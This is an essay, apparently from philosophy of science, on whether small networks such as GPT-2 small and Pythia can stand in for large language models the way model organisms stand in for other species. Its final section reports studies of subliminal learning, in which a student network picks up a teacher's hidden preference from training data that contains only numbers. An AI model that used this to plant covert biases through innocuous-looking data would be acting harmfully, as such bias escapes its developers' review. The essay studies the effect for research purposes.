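Researchers have mostly studied GPT-2 small's many abilities one at a time. For example, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The network has to supply "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. They found that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads are responsible for most of this behavior. By Ankeny and Leonelli's reply about worm laboratories, such a narrow study is acceptable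 if other researchers are combining the results, which they have done only in part.

Pythia comes closer to this criterion. Biderman and colleagues used it to study memorized text, gender bias, and how a term's frequency in the training data affects performance. Pythia's copies saved during training also let researchers watch a mechanism form. This seems close enough to development to weaken Ankeny and Leonelli's doubt about non-living things, though it doesn't give the networks an evolutionary history.

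Networks can be standardized more exactly than any animal strain. Every copy of GPT-2 small has identical weights, as does every copy of a given Pythia network. The adding network is less standardized, because researchers usually train their own and don't always use the same modulus. Even with the same training setup, a different seed generally produces different frequencies.

Identical copies have a drawback, however. A biologist who tests fifty mice from one strain learns something about how much individual mice vary, but fifty copies of GPT-2 small give the same scores for the same text, so researchers who test them have studied only one individual. They can't easily train another because OpenAI never released the training text, although outsiders have assembled a substitute. Training another Pythia model is easier because the data and training recipe are public. In *PolyPythias*, van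 der Wal and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on the seed.

Networks are also easy to intervene on. In all three cases, researchers can delete or change a known part and see what happens, which is the nearest equivalent to studying a known gene. Starting from an odd behaviour and finding the part responsible is harder. The search is short in the adding network, and in Pythia researchers can at least narrow it down by finding when the behaviour first appeared in training.

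Researchers share infrastructure for GPT-2 small and Pythia. Anyone can download both networks from Hugging Face, a company that hosts networks and here serves as a stock centre. A free software library, TransformerLens, lets users read or change the numbers inside both. A public website, Neuronpedia, catalogues features that researchers have found in GPT-2 small and some other networks. It is less clear whether anyone collects all the published findings about GPT-2 small and checks them against each other, as the curators of a good organism database would. Researchers who want an adding network can usually train one with only some code and a little computer time.

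Networks meet the community criterion least well. Interpretability researchers share tools and results freely, but they resemble scientists who use pigeons more than they resemble worm biologists. They meet as interpretability researchers rather than as users of a particular network, and they can switch from GPT-2 small to Pythia by changing a line of code. A worm biologist who switches to zebrafish has to learn new techniques and buy fish tanks. The ease of switching may be why no community has formed around a single network. This isn't obviously a loss, since it also makes networks easy to compare.

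Pythia is therefore the closest of the three to a model organism, the adding network is an experimental organism, and GPT-2 small is somewhere in between. These labels don't rank the networks, because Ankeny and Leonelli insist that experimental organisms matter just as much for answering specific questions. They also see no obvious reason to turn popular experimental organisms into model organisms. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a network can learn to add has little use for a 12-billion-parameter language model.

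### Plausibility and its critics

A network could meet all these criteria and still be a poor guide to Mistral Large 4. In their book *Model Organisms* (2020), Ankeny and Leonelli judge how good a model organism is by its plausibility. As the biologist Jessica Bolker explains in her 2022 review of the book, plausibility depends on whether scientists believe the organism works for their purposes and whether their community endorses and uses it.

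Bolker finds this odd. She argues that whether knowledge about one species carries over to another depends on how well their biological characteristics match, not on researchers' beliefs about the match, which could be mistaken. She also complains that the book contains little about validity, the main worry of scientists who want to apply animal results to people.

Bolker is right that belief can't make a result carry over. But plausibility, unlike match, can explain how biologists choose an organism before they know how well it matches anything. Ankeny and Leonelli point out in their 2011 paper that several model organisms were already being developed before anyone understood how far genes are conserved across species. The fruit fly and the roundworm turned out to be highly specialised, and many of their genes differ considerably from the corresponding mammalian genes, but the findings about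 cell death still carried over. In their 2020 book, Ankeny and Leonelli also accept that projecting from one species to many requires evidence in each case.

GPT-2 small is plausible in this sense, as researchers have kept using it for years. Their reasons for choosing it are mostly practical. *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* (Kaplan 2025) argues that neuroscientists rarely choose animals for how representative they are. Kaplan argues that cost, convenience and convention matter more, especially when an animal has already proved useful in another field and comes with methods and equipment. He concludes that many such studies provide a weak basis for extrapolation. GPT-2 small was also repurposed, since OpenAI built it to generate text. It is free, it runs on a laptop, and researchers can build on plenty of earlier work, but none of this is evidence that larger networks work the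 same way.

Convenience also changes over time. Bolker notes that some traits Ankeny and Leonelli call natural or intrinsic depend on technology. For example, the axolotl's genome is inconveniently large, but biologists can now sequence it. A network of 124 million parameters was much harder to analyze in 2019 than it is now, and researchers who still choose it for its size may be doing so out of a habit formed when they had fewer options.

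Interpretability researchers have less excuse than biologists for not checking whether a finding in one system holds in another. To find out whether a worm gene has a human counterpart that does the same job, biologists need different materials and often years of work. Someone who finds a mechanism in GPT-2 small can look for it in Pythia with much the same software. The check takes much more computing power for a network the size of Mistral Large 4, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its weights private. But when the weights are public, a claim that a finding extends to other networks shouldn't go untested for long.

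Ankeny and Leonelli also argue in their 2020 book that biologists can't adopt a technique developed on a model organism, such as a way of mapping genes, without accepting the assumptions involved in using that organism as a model. Applied to networks, this claim challenges the idea that a method can carry over from a small network even when the findings don't. The claim seems right for a tool that researchers have tried only on GPT-2 small, because anyone who relies on it elsewhere is assuming that other networks are similar in whatever respects the tool depends on. It seems too strong once researchers have tested the tool on a large network, because they then have evidence from that test and the small network was only the source of the idea.

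### Krogh organisms

Some organisms are useful in research because of a single convenient feature. The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal in which they are most convenient to study. He and Christian Bohr used tortoises to study the lungs because a tortoise's windpipe divides high in the neck, which let them study each lung separately. Neurobiologists chose squid because one of the animal's nerve fibres is so large that they could easily control the voltage across its membrane.

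The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers call these Krogh organisms. Biologists don't choose them for their similarity to other species, usually don't standardise them, and don't build lasting infrastructure around them. In general, they are a weaker basis for generalization than model organisms.

The encyclopedia's entry, published in July 2026, also has a section on artificial "organisms", meaning AI systems that researchers use in place of animals or people. *Deep Neural Networks*, a paper on computational neuroscience, recommends treating deep networks as new model systems alongside the fly, the rodent and the monkey. They are attractive partly because researchers have a network's complete wiring diagram, which they lack for most animals. An essay in The Transmitter objects that calling networks model organisms could distort funding priorities and ignores how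 much a shared evolutionary history can explain.

The encyclopedia gives several reasons to doubt that deep networks are model organisms. Animals belong to well-defined groups with a shared ancestry, which limits both what a result might apply to and which features it might concern. Networks don't share this history with animals. Researchers only partly understand how deep networks work, so it is hard to specify which systems they represent. Engineers also often build the networks' functions differently from those of the animal. According to the encyclopedia, Hardalupas (2021) concludes that deep networks are better classified as Krogh organisms, because researchers choose them for a particular problem and their target is narrow.

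These difficulties arise when a network stands in for an animal, and some of them disappear when the target is another network. Comparing two transformers doesn't require settling whether intelligence needs a biological substrate. Incomplete understanding is also less of a problem for the small network, because Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail what theirs does. The remaining difficulty is mostly that the large network is poorly understood.

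Nanda and colleagues' network is in most respects a Krogh organism. It is convenient to study because its task is finite and has a tidy mathematical structure that they could recognise in the weights. Choosing a system for a convenient feature is fine if that feature has little to do with the finding. Krogh wanted to know how lungs work, which doesn't depend much on where the windpipe divides. A Krogh organism can sometimes even support a very wide conclusion. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel by studying the squid's giant fibre, and much the same mechanism operates in far thinner fibres in other animals.

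In the adding network, the convenient feature and the finding are harder to separate. Numbers modulo 113 form a cycle, which is why circles are a good way to add them and also why the method was recognisable. Much of what language models do has no such cycle. Findings that don't depend on the cycle, such as the change from memorizing answers to computing them, are more likely to apply to language models, but they may depend on other convenient features, including the small training set. Each finding therefore needs its own check, including those from GPT-2 small, whose parts might share work because of its limited capacity in ways that a much larger network's parts don't need to.

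Hardalupas's complaint that there is no definite class to project onto also still applies in a milder form, because networks belong to too many classes. The adding network, GPT-2 small, Pythia and Mistral Large 4 are all transformers trained by gradient descent. The class of transformers trained to predict text excludes the adding network. The class of transformers that use only a fraction of their weights on any one piece of text, as Mistral Large 4 does, also excludes GPT-2 small and Pythia. Ankeny and Leonelli's criteria don't help to choose between these classes, because they describe how a community builds up and uses an organism, not which of its properties other members of its class are likely to have.

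## The argument from a shared kind

To carry a finding from the adding network to Mistral Large 4, one has to name a class that contains both and give a reason to think the finding holds across it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The small network belongs to kind K.
2. The large network belongs to K.
3. Members of K are alike in property F, or differ in F in a known way.
4. The small network has F.

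So the large network probably has F.

The first two premises are usually easy to check, and researchers who dissect small networks put most of their work into the fourth. But premises 1, 2 and 4 can all be true while the conclusion is absurd. Let K be neural networks and F be having a single layer. The adding network has F, so it would follow that Mistral Large 4 has a single layer too. The argument fails because premise 3 is false. This is why Levy and Currie require more than shared membership of a class when biologists generalize from organisms.

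A little arithmetic shows how much depends on premise 3. Suppose that a share $q$ of K's members have F, and that a researcher picks one member at random and finds F in it. If she already knew that $q$ was one half, the chance that another randomly chosen member has F is still one half. If she had no idea what $q$ was, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^2\,dq}{\int_0^1 q\,dq} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

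If she knew that K's members either all have F or all lack it, the chance is 1. She made the same observation each time. (Researchers also don't pick small networks at random. They pick them for being small, so even two thirds is too generous if F might depend on size.)

Chemists are often in the last of these positions. Millikan (1999) points out in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that someone who has found the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has found the boiling point of diethyl ether. The chemist might repeat the measurement in case of a mistake, but not because another pure sample might boil at a different temperature.

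### Properties that carry over

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a property projectable if finding it in some members of a class is a reason to expect it in others. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that the other men are. The five frequencies in the adding network vary with the seed, so they are more like being a third son. The network's use of circles might be more like conducting electricity, but we can't tell by studying that one network more closely.

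Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains the difference in terms of causes. If every observed member of a kind has some power because of its internal structure, we have reason to expect that power in other members only if we also have reason to think their internal structure is relevantly similar. Boyd describes many scientific kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For instance, members of an animal species share much of their anatomy and behaviour partly because they interbreed.

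Such clusters allow exceptions. Manx cats have no tails but are still cats. Some experimental transformers have attention layers but no MLP layers, and researchers still call them transformers. An exception does limit what one can infer, because a finding about MLP layers can't carry over to a network without any.

Some classes look like kinds but have no such cause behind them. Millikan's example is jade, a name for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, that have many properties in common, each for its own reasons. Someone who tests a piece of nephrite may correctly predict the result for jadeite, but not because the two share a nature. "Language model" is a class like this if it means anything that predicts text. A program that only counts which word most often follows which would qualify, though it has no layers or neurons. Millikan thinks there can't be one psychology for humans, apes,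 Martians and robots if all they share is a set of functions. Her argument doesn't rule out a common science of two transformers trained on similar text, because they share much more than a function. Their shared training, rather than their shared function, supports inferences from one to the other.

Boyd also argues that judgments about what is projectable always depend on background theories and that new evidence can overturn them. Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim, and choosing a definition of "transformer" cannot make it true.

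If a researcher has to know how the large network works before she can trust premise 3, she no longer needs the small one, and the whole argument seems circular. Circumstantial evidence, which Levy and Currie illustrate with the squid nerve, can avoid this problem. Before Hodgkin and Huxley published their account of the squid nerve, physiologists knew that sodium and potassium had similar effects on excitable tissue from cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and even algae. These coarse similarities made it likely, but didn't prove, that the detailed mechanism was the same. Hodgkin and Huxley said only that it "may be the same", and noted that the exact quantities might differ between species. Similarly, a researcher can check a large network for a coarse, easily tested sign of a mechanism that she has traced in detail only in a small one.

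### Kinds of artefact

Some philosophers doubt that classes of manufactured things are real kinds, since those classes depend on human purposes. This doubt applies to transformers, which exist because engineers decided to build them, unlike ether and frogs, which exist whether or not anyone classifies them.

Being man-made does not by itself defeat the argument from a shared kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that a natural kind can have man-made members, such as synthetic vitamin C. It treats kinds with only artificial members as more debatable, citing bismuth germanate, a wholly synthetic compound used in particle detectors. But a physicist who has measured the density of one pure crystal of bismuth germanate can safely predict the density of the next, which is all the argument requires.

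The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts reviews several defences of artefact kinds. Crawford Elder compares floor lamps to cats' whiskers. People copy lamps from household to household, and cats' bodies copy whiskers, because both help with getting around in the dark. On his view, this history of copying shapes each lamp more than its maker's wishes do. The account fits transformers fairly well, because engineers mostly start from an existing design that worked. Amie Thomasson accepts that artefact kinds depend on minds but still considers them real. For her, a thing belongs to such a kind only if somebody intended to make one and largely succeeded. Thomas Reydon describes a third approach, in which kinds, natural or artificial, are judged by whether they support useful inferences and explanations.

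On Thomasson's view, the adding network is a transformer because Nanda and colleagues meant to make one and did. But nobody meant it to represent numbers as points on circles. The makers' intentions can therefore settle premises 1 and 2 while leaving premise 3 open.

Boyd's examples of a gene and a fish fork suggest a way to sort engineers' labels. Geneticists must fit their definition of "gene" to how the world works, or their predictions fail. The definition of "fish fork" is largely a matter of convention. "Trained by gradient descent" names a cause that acts on every weight, so it is more like "gene". The "large" in "large language model" is closer to "fish fork", since GPT-2 small would once have qualified. Boyd's kinds can include social ones, because people's decisions change things only through ordinary causes, which researchers can study. But engineers can alter a design faster than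 evolution alters a frog, so evidence for premise 3 may go out of date.

### One property and four kinds

A commercial chat assistant is a language model, a network trained by gradient descent, and usually a transformer. It is also an assistant trained on feedback. After learning to predict text, it was trained further to make it more likely to give the kinds of replies that people or other systems rated highly. These kinds don't nest neatly, since some transformers classify pictures and some language models aren't transformers. The philosopher John Dupré thinks this is normal. Gardeners call the calla lily a lily and botanists don't, and he would say that each classification is legitimate for its own purposes.

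The choice of K matters, though, because premise 3 can be true of one kind and false of another. For example, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied one property in 2022, an abrupt improvement during training in the use of earlier text. They traced it to induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated phrases. If a text has mentioned Umberto D'Ancona once and the word "Umberto" comes up again, an induction head makes "D'Ancona" more likely. To make this possible, a head in one layer records at each position which piece of text came just before. A head in a later layer then finds a position whose record matches the current word and copies the text at that position.

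- **Networks trained by gradient descent.** The adding network and a chat assistant both belong. But so do picture classifiers with no attention heads, so premise 3 is false and the argument fails at once.
- **Transformers.** Both networks still belong, and premise 3 is still false. A compiled transformer has no training during which anything could improve. A one-layer transformer has no later layer to carry out the second step.
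- **Transformer language models with at least two layers.** Here premise 3 has real support. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, and every one with more than a single layer went through the change, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion pieces of text. The adding network has dropped out, but a two-layer network trained on text is a member and is still small.
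- **Assistants trained on feedback.** They presumably share the property, because they learn to predict text first. No very small network belongs, since a two-layer network can't hold a useful conversation for anyone to rate.

The last kind supports many inferences that the others don't. Someone who has studied one assistant can expect another to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions, and probably to refuse some requests. But small networks don't belong to this kind, so a researcher can't use one as a specimen of it. For the induction heads, the third kind is best because it is narrow enough to make premise 3 plausible and wide enough to include networks that someone can take apart. For another property, a different kind might be best, or none may work.

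### Representative of and representative for

Ankeny and Leonelli report that the economist and philosopher Mary Morgan distinguishes what an organism is representative of from what it is representative for. The laboratory mouse is representative of mice and may be representative for humans. Ankeny and Leonelli take this to be a difference in representational scope, narrow in the first case and broad in the second.

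Creager, Lunbeck and Wise draw a related contrast in *Science without laws*, a book excerpt published in The Scientist. They say that laboratory organisms serve as models *for* human attributes, not as models *of* humans. They also count single proteins, such as haemoglobin, and particular lakes, such as Linsley Pond in Connecticut, as model systems.

In Morgan's terms, the adding network is representative of one-layer transformers trained to add, and people hope that it is representative for language models. Choosing a wider kind that includes both, such as transformers, doesn't close the gap, just as calling a mouse representative of mammals doesn't make it a better guide to people. The wider label only makes the doubtful step harder to see, because the step becomes part of premise 3, which now has to hold for many more things. Calling the network "representative for" language models at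 least makes it clear that there is a step to justify.

### Correcting for size

Premise 3 allows the members of K to differ in size, and even in the degree to which they have F, as long as somebody knows how F differs between them. A sceptic might object that no choice of kind can help, because Mistral Large 4 is so big that it is a different sort of thing from the adding network. Size can matter, but a difference in size alone doesn't violate the premise.

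Biologists do this with metabolism. Across mammals, the energy an animal uses at rest rises roughly as the 0.75 power of its mass, a regularity known as Kleiber's law. A 70 kg human has 3,500 times the mass of a 20 g mouse, so the law predicts a ratio of metabolic rates of

$$\left(\frac{70{,}000\ \text{g}}{20\ \text{g}}\right)^{0.75} = 3{,}500^{0.75} \approx 455$$

A biologist who assumed that a gram of human uses as much energy as a gram of mouse would predict that a human uses 3,500 times as much energy as a mouse, and would be wrong by a factor of nearly eight. With the law relating energy use to body size, the biologist could make a good estimate for humans from the mouse. But biologists could not have found that law by studying mice alone. They needed measurements from many species of different sizes.

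Biologists can even use this approach for animals they can't measure. The colossal squid weighs around half a ton and lives too deep for anyone to study its metabolism directly. Levy and Currie describe how Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolism from smaller squid of the same family, spanning four orders of magnitude in size, and a general model of metabolism. The estimate was so low that Rosa and Seibel doubted the animal's reputation as a fast hunter. They proposed that it floats and waits for prey to run into its hooks.

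Such estimates depend heavily on the exponent. Some biologists have argued for two thirds instead of three quarters, which would make the human's rate about 230 times the mouse's, or half the first figure. The choice would matter more over the wider, 4.4-million-fold gap between the adding network and Mistral Large 4, where the two estimates would differ by a factor of 3.6.

Engineers have laws of this type for networks. The loss of a language model falls as a power of its size, and a related rule lets them choose a large network's learning rate from tests on small ones. These laws hold for series of networks that differ mainly in scale. No such series connects the adding network to Mistral Large 4, since one adds numbers and the other predicts text. A law for the loss also doesn't directly describe mechanisms, so a researcher who wants to adjust a finding about attention heads for network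 size needs to measure attention heads in networks of several sizes.

### Abilities that appear above a threshold

A power law can't help if a property is absent below some size and present above it. The small network then lacks F, so premise 4 is false and there is nothing to carry over to larger networks. It is more dangerous to conclude that large networks can't do something because small ones can't.

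In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases that seemed to fit this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance on a test of such an ability stays at the level of guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above that level. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Wei and colleagues say that many other abilities improve smoothly with size, some get worse, and some never rise above chance in any model.

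Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a network gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Counting only fully correct answers can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

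The dispute is unresolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists emergent abilities among the most interesting effects of scale, but also sets out Schaeffer and colleagues' case that they may be a mirage. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that smoother measures remove the jump for some abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, which leaves open whether they would do so for the others. It also mentions a proposal that larger models are simply better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions.

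How much small networks can show about an ability depends a good deal on whether its sudden jump in larger networks is real or comes from the scoring. A network that never gets a sum completely right can still provide a point on the curve if there is a smoother measure, such as the number of correct digits. Without such a measure, the small network's failures don't show how far away the threshold is. Even a jump that comes from the scoring can matter in practice, since a person who needs the right total has little use for four correct digits out of five.

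The threshold may be one of training loss rather than size. The review of developmental interpretability describes a view that a network stays at chance on a hard task until its training loss falls below a certain value. Larger networks would then pass the threshold because they reach a lower loss. If so, the useful kind is language models that have reached that loss, and a small network that can't reach it is outside the kind.

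This view might connect two sorts of jump that are easily confused. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) compares abrupt changes in miniature networks to the abilities that appeared in GPT-3. But the miniature networks changed during training, as the adding network did, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished networks of different sizes. The first sort of jump would produce the second if larger networks reached the critical loss during training and smaller ones didn't. That is plausible, but the resemblance between two steep curves is weak evidence for it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* also reports results consistent with a sudden transition, but acknowledges that its range of sizes is too limited to settle the matter.

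Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as networks grow. If they are right, finding a small network harmless in tests is poor evidence that a larger one of the same design is harmless.

A threshold is much less of a problem when its cause is known. Water striders can stand on a pond and mice can't, because an animal ten times as long, with the same shape, weighs a thousand times as much, while surface tension can hold up only about ten times the weight. Someone who had measured only insects could therefore estimate the size at which animals become too heavy to stand on water. Induction heads also have a threshold with a known cause. They need two layers because the second step uses the result of the first, so researchers know in advance that a one-layer network is useless for studying them and that a two-layer network might be enough. When nobody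 can explain an ability's threshold, researchers have to test networks on both sides of it.

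## Common descent and what might replace it

Biologists can justify generalizing from flies to mice by pointing to their common ancestry. Most small networks are not related in this way to the large networks people want to understand, because each began with its own random weights. Anyone who generalizes from small networks to large ones therefore needs another justification.

### Three routes from one organism to another

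Levy and Currie describe three ways to apply a finding from one organism to others. The most direct is to check the other organisms for it. For example, molecular geneticists who discover a DNA sequence in one species often search for it in another, then test whether it does the same thing there. They use the first species to learn what to look for, not as a stand-in for the second.

Biologists who can't check directly may have circumstantial evidence. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that other animals' nerves might work like the squid's because sodium and potassium had similar effects on both.

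The remaining route is phylogeny, the pattern of descent that connects species. Rosa and Seibel used it when they estimated the colossal squid's metabolism from its smaller relatives. Levy and Currie split this inference into two steps. The smaller squid have similar metabolisms, so their common ancestor probably had that kind of metabolism too. The colossal squid descends from the same ancestor, so it probably inherited that metabolism. Biologists often use ancestry and circumstantial evidence together.

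Species can also resemble each other because they evolved the same trait separately. Biologists call such traits homoplastic, and they call traits inherited from a common ancestor homologous. The bones in a bat's wing and a human arm are homologous, but the wings of bats and butterflies are homoplastic, because their last common ancestor had no wings. The two-step inference works only for homologous traits, since the common ancestor never had a homoplastic trait to pass on.

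### How ancestry supports an inference

Some invented numbers show how much ancestry can help. Suppose there is an even chance that the common ancestor of two species had a certain trait. If it did, each species has kept the trait with probability 0.9. If it didn't, each has evolved the trait separately with probability 0.05. Before anyone looks, the chance that the second species has the trait is 0.475. Once a biologist finds it in the first species, the chance rises to

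$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.05^2}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86$$

The biologist has not compared the two species in any other respect. Suppose the trait evolves so easily that a species whose ancestor lacked it acquires it half the time. The chance that the second species has the trait is then 0.70 before the biologist examines the first, and finding the trait in the first raises it only to 0.76.

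Morgan could expect flies and rabbits to share many features, including some he had never thought of, because both had inherited them from a common ancestor. Levy and Currie therefore think ancestry can replace the feature-by-feature comparison that Volterra had to make.

Such an inference extends further for some traits than for others. Levy and Currie say it is usually safe to assume that the most basic traits change least, and the mechanism of heredity is one of the most basic. Biologists also need to know which species are related. Bacteria pass genes to their neighbours as well as to their offspring, which makes their lineages hard to trace. Some microbiologists therefore object to generalizing from *E. coli* to other single-celled organisms.

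Levy and Currie think this kind of inference is unique to biology. Physicists and economists use analogies at least as freely as biologists do, but inference from ancestry requires a process that copies traits faithfully from one generation to the next. Evolutionary theory describes such a process and so explains why relatives should be alike. In an endnote they soften the claim to "nearly unique", because researchers have applied similar methods to languages and other cultural products.

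Ankeny and Leonelli put less weight on ancestry. In their 2020 book, they agree that biologists can treat an organism as a sample of a larger group because the group shares an evolutionary history. But because some relatives share much more than others, Ankeny and Leonelli still ask for evidence about each projection.

The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Levy and Currie also say that biologists often can't tell how far a result extends. It matters more for networks, because there would be little hope of generalizing between networks with no common ancestor if only shared ancestry could justify it. But if ancestry only makes a projection reasonable enough to test, something else might do the same.

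Any substitute for common descent also has to avoid a circular problem in which one must understand the target before one can trust the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, as the cognitive scientist Sean Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

### Shared design, training and text

The most obvious thing two transformers share is their architecture. Architecture limits what a network can compute, so two networks with the same architecture should share some inabilities, such as a one-layer transformer's inability to form induction heads. But it leaves much else undetermined. For example, the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two networks.

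Networks that share a training procedure should learn in similar ways. Gradient descent works in small steps, so networks might learn the most useful and easily learned things first, and in roughly the same order. The procedure doesn't fully determine the final network, because the starting weights are random and engineers choose settings such as weight decay.

Networks trained on the same data should learn the same facts and biases, and also the mechanisms useful for predicting that data. An attention head that completes repeated phrases helps a network predict almost any body of text, but not a dataset made up only of sums.

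Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how alike networks are when they share all three of these things. He first distinguished five things people might mean when they say that two networks have the same mechanism. Parts of the two networks might do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions in the space of possible weights. Two networks can match in some of these respects and not in others.

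Trott studied heads that attend to the piece of text immediately before the current one. He tested 36 Pythia networks, nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in their training. He ran each network on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For each sentence, a head's score was the average share of its attention on the previous piece, leaving out the first piece, which has nothing before it. A head that always attended only to the previous piece would score 1.

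The networks agreed closely about when such heads form. At every size, strong attention to the previous piece appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion pieces of text. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the highest score. The average correlation between two networks' training curves was 0.99 if they were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. (These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then climb at about the same time will correlate strongly.)

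The layer in which the heads form was much less consistent. In the smallest networks, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and the layer varied even more between sizes. As network size increased, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. A researcher could use a regular trend like this to correct a finding for size, at least within this family.

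*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) provides similar evidence for a more complex mechanism. It reports that attention heads that may help a network settle the meaning of an ambiguous word began to form at similar times in the 14-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia.

Trott's study is good evidence that a finding about timing can carry over from one Pythia network to another, but it doesn't show why. All 36 networks have the same basic architecture, training procedure and text, so any of these could be responsible. He also deliberately chose an easy case. The previous word helps predict the next one in nearly any text, and even very small networks can learn to attend to it. He measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the network's predictions. And Mistral Large 4 has about 2,400 times as many parameters as the largest network he tested.

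### Weights that networks inherit

Some networks do have ancestors. Fine-tuning, such as the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, starts from the network's existing weights. Two assistants fine-tuned from the same network are almost literally relatives, and they should share even arbitrary traits, such as which attention head in layer 3 attends to the previous word. These traits fit Levy and Currie's definition of homology, although Levy and Currie were not writing about networks.

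In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that seemed to depend on this kind of relationship. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one network, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a second network, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats, even though its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

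According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between networks with independent starting weights, and offered a mathematical reason why a shared start would matter. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's extra training then shifts its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight does. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights move by

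$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever $x$ is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can move the student's weights in the same direction as the training that made the teacher's output favor cats. If the student had started from different weights, its table $J$ would differ and the argument would fail.

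*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a link inside the teacher between a preference for an animal and slight changes in the numbers it produces. The student needs the same link to pick up the preference. If training on similar data doesn't produce that link by itself, only networks that started out alike will share it. Similarly, if a homologous trait is very unlikely to evolve twice, we would expect species to share it only through common descent.

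Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer doesn't require teacher and student to share a starting point, though sharing one helps a great deal. They varied what teacher and student had in common, both in Pythia networks and in OLMo networks of about a billion parameters. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely to name the chosen animal than any of the controls, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased network.

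| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia network | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo network | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
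| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia networks of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

There were more successes than chance would produce in every row, so "only when they share a starting point" is too strong. But the gains were far larger when teacher and student came from the same finished network. Sharing the random weights from before training helped much less, and in OLMo it seems to have helped no more than sharing the text. The ancestor that matters most is therefore a recent one. (To vary the starting weights alone, Tang and colleagues had to train two Pythia networks themselves, because the ones that were supposed to differ in this way turned out not to.)

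Tang and colleagues also trained the student on a richer signal than lists of numbers, using the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next piece of text. A preference for bears carried over in 26 of 30 pairings of different networks, and teachers from the student's own network had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer occurred because the probabilities include those of animal names. When they excluded those names in a version that used only the teacher's most likely pieces of text, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though some of the transfer between copies of the same network survived.

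The effect can be fragile even between close relatives. Nief and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter network called Qwen, mostly training a small add-on to its weights with a method called LoRA. The strength of the effect depended on the size of the add-on, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same opening instruction as in training, and in 13 per cent when it had none. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so training all the weights doesn't always remove the effect.

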